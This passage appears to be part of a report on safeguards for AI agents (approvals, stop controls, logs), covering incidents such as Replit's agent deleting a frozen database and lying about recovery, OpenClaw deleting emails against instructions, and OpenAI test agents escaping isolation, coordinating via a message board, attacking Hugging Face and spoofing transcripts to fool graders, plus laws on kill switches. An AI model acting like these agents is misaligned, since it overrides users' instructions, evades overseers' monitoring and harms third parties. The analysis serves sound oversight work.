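Reading a request may be a small part of the delay. If an agent asks for approval ten times in a task, and each request waits five minutes for somebody to notice it, the waiting adds 50 minutes to the task, even though reading all ten requests takes only five.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. With manual approval, a single request at 10:05 could have held up the whole night's work. This is Anthropic's account of satisfied customers, and longer runs don't prove that the work is good.

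A firm could instead pay people to answer at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. At $90 an hour, that costs about $790,000 a year. Several agents could share the reviewer, who would then get requests faster and tire sooner.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer service task in banking. Payments for the model's input and output make up another 20 to 25%. The figures exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey gives no sample, method or number of reviews behind the oversight figure. The Business Times article repeats that figure as something McKinsey "found", though it adds that the numbers will differ elsewhere.

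Oversight's percentage of the total cost can also rise when the amount of reviewing stays the same. Suppose oversight costs $72 of every $100, the model costs $23, and everything else costs $5. If the model's price halves, oversight rises to 81% because the total is smaller. To decide whether to keep a confirmation step, a firm needs to know the number of requests, the minutes each takes and the losses the step prevents. McKinsey gives one figure of this kind, for banks taking on new customers, where it expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. The 70 to 75% figure is for a different task.

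### Dividing the decisions

Some customers in Vorwerck's account divide the work between people and the classifier. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto returns to manual checks when an agent can change production systems. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Both kept for human review the actions whose effects would be hardest to contain.

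The firm could let the document agent read and draft without checks, and prohibit it from sending files from other clients' folders. A classifier could review external emails without attachments, including any with a confidential paragraph pasted into the body. Alvarez would approve emails with attachments through the authorization server, in batches where possible.

Alvarez shouldn't set these boundaries alone, because the firm and its clients would bear most of the loss from a leak. A partner responsible for confidentiality is better placed to decide what the agent may never do and how much risk is acceptable. The partner can leave the decision on each email to Alvarez. For the largest disclosures, the firm could require both to approve.

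The firm should then record how often each type of confirmation leads a reviewer to refuse or change an action, and plant errors to estimate how many reviewers miss. If a confirmation rarely changes anything and reviewers catch only 5% of the planted errors, the firm could show them more information, group the requests or have a classifier do the check. It might still require a person's approval for accountability, but it shouldn't expect that approval to prevent many mistakes.

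## What did the safeguards do in real incidents?

A few incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to compare. This section compares whether the agent had to wait for approval, whether anyone tried to stop it and how long that took, what the logs contained, and when somebody read them. Two of the incidents happened to people using agents for ordinary work. The others come from inside AI companies, and the largest began as a test with reduced safeguards.

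### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from Replit to build a web app around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code so that nothing would change, but on the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion.

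Lemkin's instructions imitated two of the three safeguards, interruption and human confirmation. The freeze was an order to stop, given in advance. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which would have given him a chance to refuse. The agent deleted the database anyway, so evidently nothing outside the model enforced either instruction. If the harness had withdrawn the agent's permission to change the live database when the freeze began, the deletion would have failed regardless of the model's output.

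Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. Given these warnings, that would have been a good time to reduce what the agent could do.

Nobody interrupted the deletion, because Lemkin learned of it only afterwards. The agent claimed that he couldn't get the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. A reposted article, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that Replit recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding the database by hand.

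According to the same documentation, the rollback also reverts the agent's conversation, so a user who restores a database this way could lose the record of how it disappeared. A firm should keep its action log where a rollback can't alter it.

Much of the public evidence comes from screenshots Lemkin posted, in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". As Shavit and colleagues warned, the explanations an agent gives afterwards are poor evidence of what went wrong. A timestamped log of the agent's database commands would have been more useful.

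### OpenClaw and the inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed her agent misbehaving while it was happening. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, for managing her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her main one. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that it reportedly tried to delete them.

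Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it, and the deletions ended only when, in her words, she "killed all the processes on the host", IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports.

It is unclear how long that took. If the agent deleted one email per second, deleting 200 would take less than three and a half minutes, so the distance to the computer mattered a lot. A stop button on the phone would have helped if it stopped the harness directly instead of sending the agent another message. An email account that let the agent label messages but not delete them would also have helped.

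It is also unclear why the agent ignored the instruction to wait. Yue suspects that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. An instruction that exists only in the conversation can be lost this way, and the agent then continues without it. Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something.

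If compaction was the cause, the weeks with the test inbox may not have exposed the problem, because a small inbox might never fill the model's context. Trials on dummy data should therefore include a run long enough to trigger compaction, then check whether the agent still asks before it acts. A confirmation rule in the harness avoids the problem, since compaction changes only what the model sees.

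The agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but models usually learn nothing from a run, so the promise didn't protect Yue.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

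No person had to approve the agents' actions. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, including the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests and the automated review in Codex. The remaining safeguards were isolation, monitoring, and staff who could stop a run.

The monitoring did raise alerts. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives this sequence:

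- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cyber test and found that agents were passing messages through a shared software repository. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
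- On Sunday 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the repository out of service, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- On 6 July, staff brought a rebuilt repository online, and the cyber tests resumed the next day. By just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents had reached the internet again.
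- On Sunday 19 July, a third alert began the investigation that eventually connected OpenAI to the attack. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days.

OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, and people investigated it. The company could apparently have ended the run, but the safeguard failed because somebody decided not to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing and failing to act on several signs, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

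Stopping the run that day probably wouldn't have prevented the breach by itself. The attack came from new runs that began on 7 July, and the agents used a weakness that OpenAI hadn't yet discovered. OpenAI did stop the tests quite thoroughly on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The decision to resume therefore looks at least as important as the decision not to stop. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests off until it understood how the agents were communicating and why.

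OpenAI's incident response leaders decided on the restart without knowing what others had already found in the records. According to the company, the leaders didn't realize in early July that the message board existed or that the agents' messages were important. Another team had seen a message board in May, and responders had described the board in June.

### Two companies stop the same agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from its security data. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports. Hugging Face's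 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

This stop worked only for Hugging Face, which could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no control over their harness or model. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's research environment were still breaking into other parts of that environment.

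OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. At 16:48, almost five hours after the alert, an agent created a new administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

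OpenAI blocked the cyber test from running at all on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Some of these steps were precautions and don't mean that agents were still attacking anything. But OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find every copy, even though it owned the harness and the model and controlled the research environment, so a firm should know where its agents are running before it has to stop them.

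OpenAI learned by accident that it had a role in the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

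The matching credentials linked the two companies' records, as a correlation identifier would. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done, but four days earlier it had written publicly that it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't realised what they contained.

### A new default for alerts

OpenAI has since started paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that automatically ends a test when the staff who were paged don't respond.

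Under the new rule, a run continues only if someone has a reason to let it, whereas on 27 June the run apparently continued by default. The change should help in cases like that one, in which responders knew which test was responsible but underestimated the danger. It will also interrupt harmless runs that can't be cleared within half an hour, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows what to pause. The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity by accounts associated with the shared repository, and OpenAI only later connected it to the cyber test. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads had also used one shared credential for that repository, which would have made it harder to tell different agents' requests apart. Separate credentials and a run identifier in every log entry would make a half-hour deadline easier to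 meet.

### What investigators got from the logs

Hugging Face's investigators used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company reports that this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A firm that plans to use a model to analyse its logs after an attack should test beforehand whether the model will process them.

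*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the attacking agent left on a code sandbox. These logs were part of the evidence, but investigators can't count on an attacker leaving them. The figure covers only the actions that Hugging Face was able to recover.

METR and Redwood had better access and a much larger pile. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words and word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they value at roughly $400,000. They found several weaknesses in the records:

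- The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct these, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's environment had reset. The researchers estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
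- A large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. Someone or something ended those runs, but the records they received didn't show what.

Some agents had also tampered with the transcripts. They expected an automated grader to use the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

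All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. The researchers can't rule out that they missed more careful tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This claim is hard to reconcile with altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, unless the graders and monitors use a different record or the two organisations mean different things by "affected".

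Dai and colleagues had to falsify records themselves for their study, but here the agents falsified them without being asked. This strengthens the case for a second writer, since a record that depends on the agent's computer can become unreliable once the agent controls that computer.

The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It sometimes made errors that they didn't notice for a while, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident of being able to tell.

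METR's work is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. It does not confirm OpenAI's account of the alerts and shutdowns, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. The account of the 27 June alert therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. That account is easier to believe than a claim of success would be, because it is embarrassing to admit.

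### How far a test without safeguards carries over

OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved very differently. In its later experiments, agents tried to compromise infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when they ran with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). OpenAI also reports that the automated review in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, and that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

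These are a developer's claims about its own safeguards, and OpenAI calls the experiments with Codex preliminary. The company also tuned its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, which makes any detector look better than it would have at the time. Paging the security team earlier would have helped only if the team had stopped the run, which it didn't do on 27 June.

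Still, the test was too unusual to be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would do something similar. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that summarises letters for a law firm has fewer reasons to look for a way out.

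The human errors in the incident are more relevant to other companies, because staff anywhere can misjudge an alert, restart a system too early or fail to pass on what another team has seen, whatever model they use. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, also recommends that companies run stop drills with several agents working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

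Other problems took longer to surface. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its agents during tests that dated back to April. It may have known about them for some time before publishing, so it could have noticed them sooner than the dates suggest. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. A stop button would have been useless during those weeks because OpenAI didn't know about the access.

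### Three actions that Anthropic says it blocked

Anthropic describes three occasions on which the automated review in Claude Code blocked a harmful action by an agent inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier refused, and the user was able to decide what to do next.
- During a long session, an agent tried to end processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.
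- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In all three cases, the agent was trying to do its job but chose a bad way to do it. The check came before the action, which Lemkin and Yue had asked for but didn't get. It ran outside the agent, so it would still have run if the agent had forgotten an instruction.

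This is the company's own account of a product it sells, and it has published no logs of these cases. It chose three successes and doesn't say how many similar actions the classifier missed over the same period. We also can't tell whether a person would have caught them.

### Which incidents become public

Prevented harm rarely makes the news. If Yue had refused a request to delete 200 emails, she would have had little reason to post about it. Her job also made the story more interesting. According to Fortune (2026), she was the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. An accountant who lost the same emails would probably have told only a few colleagues. Perez's statistics on 1,213 incidents have the same reporting bias.

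AI companies also decide much of what outsiders can learn about their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many runs took place. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Counting the refusals, interruptions and blocked actions that prevented harm would be just as useful, since a firm needs those counts to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

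The cases in the table therefore show only at which point each safeguard worked or failed, not how often it works. The attack on Hugging Face appears twice because the two companies saw it at different times and could stop different things.

| Case | Approval before acting | Attempt to stop | Time taken | Logs, and when people read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Requested in the chat, not enforced | Freeze ordered in advance; nobody interrupted the deletion | Deletion finished before the user knew | Chat and screenshots, read afterwards |
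| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Requested in the chat, not enforced | Typed commands failed; killing the processes worked | Unclear; reportedly more than 200 emails deleted | Chat messages, read during and after the deletions |
| OpenAI's first alert, 27 June 2026 | None | Staff advised that a stop wasn't required | Eight days until they took the repository offline | Responders investigated the alert, but leaders didn't learn its significance |
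| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | None | Security team cut network access | Almost 58 hours from the first extraction of production data | Security data revealed the attack; investigators then analysed over 17,000 events in hours |
| The same agents, as seen by OpenAI from 19 July | None; automated review was off | Staff ended the tests, then shut down the models | Ten days from the alert to the last shutdown | Alert came almost six days after the attack; outside researchers read transcripts in July and August |
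| Three actions inside Anthropic (company's account) | Automated review | Not needed | Blocked before execution | Company published short descriptions but no logs |

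## Who requires these safeguards, and which products provide them?

As of December 2026, governments and standards bodies mostly recommend rather than require logs, stop controls and confirmations for AI agents. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, but it covers only certain uses of AI, and its rules on these safeguards don't apply until December 2027.

### The EU's AI Act

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking exams. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that summarises files and emails them to a lawyer probably falls under neither. The same agent would be high-risk if a firm used it to rank job applicants, even if its model, harness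 and tools stayed the same.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, as Zhao and colleagues report. The main ones are:

- Article 12 requires that the system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime.
- Articles 19 and 26 require providers (who supply the system) and deployers (who use it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
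- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 26 requires a deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to suspend its use, and to tell the supplier and the national authority.

None of these articles requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

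Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the incidents of 2026, since companies disclosed what their agents had done within about four months. But Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, so a company could keep a log for years and still be unable to show who received an email.

According to Perez, the Act gives no public authority the power to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling its use. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in an emergency, the Act relies on the deployer to decide whether its own system has become risky. It then sets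 out who must notify whom, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

A company can also become a provider without building a model if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned a general-purpose assistant into a tool for screening CVs could therefore owe the Article 14 duties itself, even though another company runs the model. The original provider must normally cooperate and give reasonable technical access, unless it specified that its system must not become high-risk. Perez warns that the duty can fall on the party less able to stop the system. An employer should check the vendor's terms before repurposing a system in this way.

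### Korea, China and Vietnam

Since 2020, the head of any central government agency in Korea has been able to order a developer, provider or user to shut down an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive an order it has no means of carrying out.

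Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee it. It also requires certain operators to monitor for safety accidents and respond to them. Both duties seem to depend on having a way to stop the system, but Perez finds no requirement to have one. The minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

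China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to restrict or stop the service and store the records. They probably would not cover an agent that files documents inside a company. Earlier rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control illegal content. Perez concludes that none of the Chinese rules in his survey deals with interrupting a running AI system.

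Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

### What a survey of forty instruments found

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven include a binding requirement on stopping AI systems. These are the EU's AI Act, two laws in Korea, two sets of rules in China, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act.

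The figure of seven out of forty understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, and three are international agreements. Of the remaining fifteen national and regional measures, seven contain a binding requirement. Perez also excluded laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so an operator of self-driving cars may have stopping duties that the survey doesn't count.

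But the seven laws are also weaker than they sound, because only the EU's Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others act on a service or its use. For example, if a customer alters a system so that it can't label its output as AI-generated, California's law makes the provider revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

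Perez identifies several things that are missing even from the binding laws:

- None provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, and none covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply.
- None specifies the order in which to shut things down, or what counts as a safe state.
- Apart from China's rules on human-like services, none specifies what to preserve when a system stops.
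- None gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

Developers' own frameworks don't fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published conditions under which they would delay or withhold a model, but Perez found nothing in those frameworks about halting a model already in use. Microsoft goes further in its general standard for AI development, which says its developers should explain to the people responsible how to interrupt a system and document how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere. But the standard doesn't require them to build the ability to interrupt.

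### Proposed laws in the United States

American federal law doesn't give any official a dedicated power to halt an AI system. An executive order from June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to powerful models, and states that it does not create any mandatory approval for new ones. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September covers controls and audits but not stopping AI systems. California and New York require developers by law to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but neither state's law lets officials stop the model afterwards.

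The most detailed proposal is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would cover companies that offer other people an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

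1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. Cut off its users.
3. Suspend a particular account or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

After a *covered incident*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these. The company would have to preserve the model and its telemetry (operating data), warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify by audit or inspection. These provisions would fill two of the gaps in existing law by requiring the company to save the evidence and the government to check that the system had stopped. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would meanwhile stay in force.

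One category of covered incident is unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other categories, which have no minimum harm, include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the last category could include minor failures by office agents, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

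The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack didn't count. The Secretary could have replied that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the sponsors may not have had such a case in mind.

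By early October the bill had one cosponsor and was with a subcommittee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models but let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would cover ordinary software, such as doctors' tools for analysing prescriptions. Paul suggested a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already quoted senators as saying that none of the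 AI bills before them was moving.

### California's shutdown proposal

California has moved faster, though it still has no shutdown law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026 he reopened the question with an executive order. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but didn't require a kill switch.

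Their report proposes letting state officials order a halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and then investigate what had happened. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes these conditions and notes that the recommendations aren't binding.

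The report also recommends that large developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and that they report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use its shutdown power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself.

On 23 November, Newsom announced draft legislation from his administration and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), so the proposal could survive even if lawmakers miss Newsom's deadline.

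| Measure | Latest known status | Who could stop the system | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The deployer or its overseer | The deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Korea's informatization law | In force | Developer, provider or user, on any central agency's order | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force | Developer or provider, or a state agency by order | A serious incident |
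| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House subcommittee in October 2026 | The company, on the Homeland Security Secretary's order | A covered incident has already happened |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track blocked in September 2026 | The company | The company decides |
| California's proposal | Draft legislation in November 2026 | State officials, by order | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |

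The federal bill and the California proposal differ most on timing. Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident before acting, whereas California could act on evidence that one was coming. Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but it increases the risk of shutting down a system that would have caused no harm.

An American shutdown order would do little to help a firm whose document agent is emailing the wrong files. The order would apply to the company that provides the model, and it might also disable agents at thousands of other firms. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer should control the switch when AI is part of a company's software. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and that firms should control their own agents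 instead. Others interviewed for the article recommend measures that a firm can take without a new law: giving each agent its own identity, routing its tool calls through a gateway, and issuing credentials that expire.

### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Official guidance is often more useful to a deployer than the laws because it deals with agents directly. A detailed example is the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May.

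It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and sent messages, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's usual work. Users could add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount. For the riskiest actions, reviewers might have to write a reason before they approve or reject them. If the approval system fails or no reviewer is reachable, the agent shouldn't be able to act.

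IMDA advises organisations to decide first what they want a log for, then give priority to high-risk activities such as database changes and financial transactions. It also says that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. Under its framework, the response to an alert depends on how serious the problem is. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one might require pausing the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic failure calls for terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

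IMDA also prefers rules that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue both gave their agents instructions that nothing enforced.

Some of the advice on reviewers is less convincing. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and treating a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them is a better test. It also recommends short approval requests instead of long logs, but people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved unsafe requests most often when they saw only a short description. Short requests are therefore good only if they still describe what the action will do.

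### Technical standards

Technical standards cover narrower parts of the problem. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, contains guidance on rolling a system back and turning features off. Under guidelines published by a Chinese standards committee in May 2026, service providers should establish "emergency intervention mechanisms". Perez classes all three as non-binding.

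The Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity is the most specific text on agents' logs and approvals. It requires tamper-evident audit records and requires an authorization grant to back any confirmation given in the agent's own interface. These requirements apply only to those who choose to implement the draft, and they create no legal duty. The draft also leaves each deployer to write its own policies and compliance criteria, so a company could follow it closely and still allow its agent to email anyone.

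Its list of minimum audit fields omits an action's arguments, but the security organisation OWASP, in its 2026 list of risks for agents, recommends logging them. A deployer can combine the two to log who authorised an email and where it went. Zhao and colleagues found that NIST's draft on documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for future work. An agent's approval rules belong to the system, so a vendor could document its model fully under that draft without describing when the agent asks for permission.

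### What products do by default

Vendors set quite different defaults for confirmation. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. People who had already chosen a fixed default in Claude Code kept it. Large organisations initially had to opt in, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. Administrators can choose a default for everyone or turn automated review off.

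CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, still asks a person about most consequential actions. IMDA's framework includes Tencent's description of the defaults:

| Action | CodeBuddy's default |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, valid for that session |
| Running a shell command | Approval, then permanent for that project or command |
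| Fetching something from the web | Approval |
| Using an outside tool | Depends on rules; the user must first confirm trust in a new tool server |

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. If a command resembles one that the user has permanently approved but looks riskier, it can ask again. This should limit the damage from permanent approvals, provided the software detects the riskier command. Tencent gives no figures on how often it detects such commands, or on how many prompts users see in a day.

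Singapore's government has also tried to reduce approval prompts. GovTech, the agency that builds its digital services, gave coding agents to its staff in October 2025, initially for lower-risk systems and without access to external tool servers. It later let users run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no approval, to reduce the load on reviewers. During the first phase, GovTech began preparing central logging and monitoring for the second. Limiting the agents' access first was a reasonable way to contain the risk, but an earlier central log would have given the agency more to learn from.

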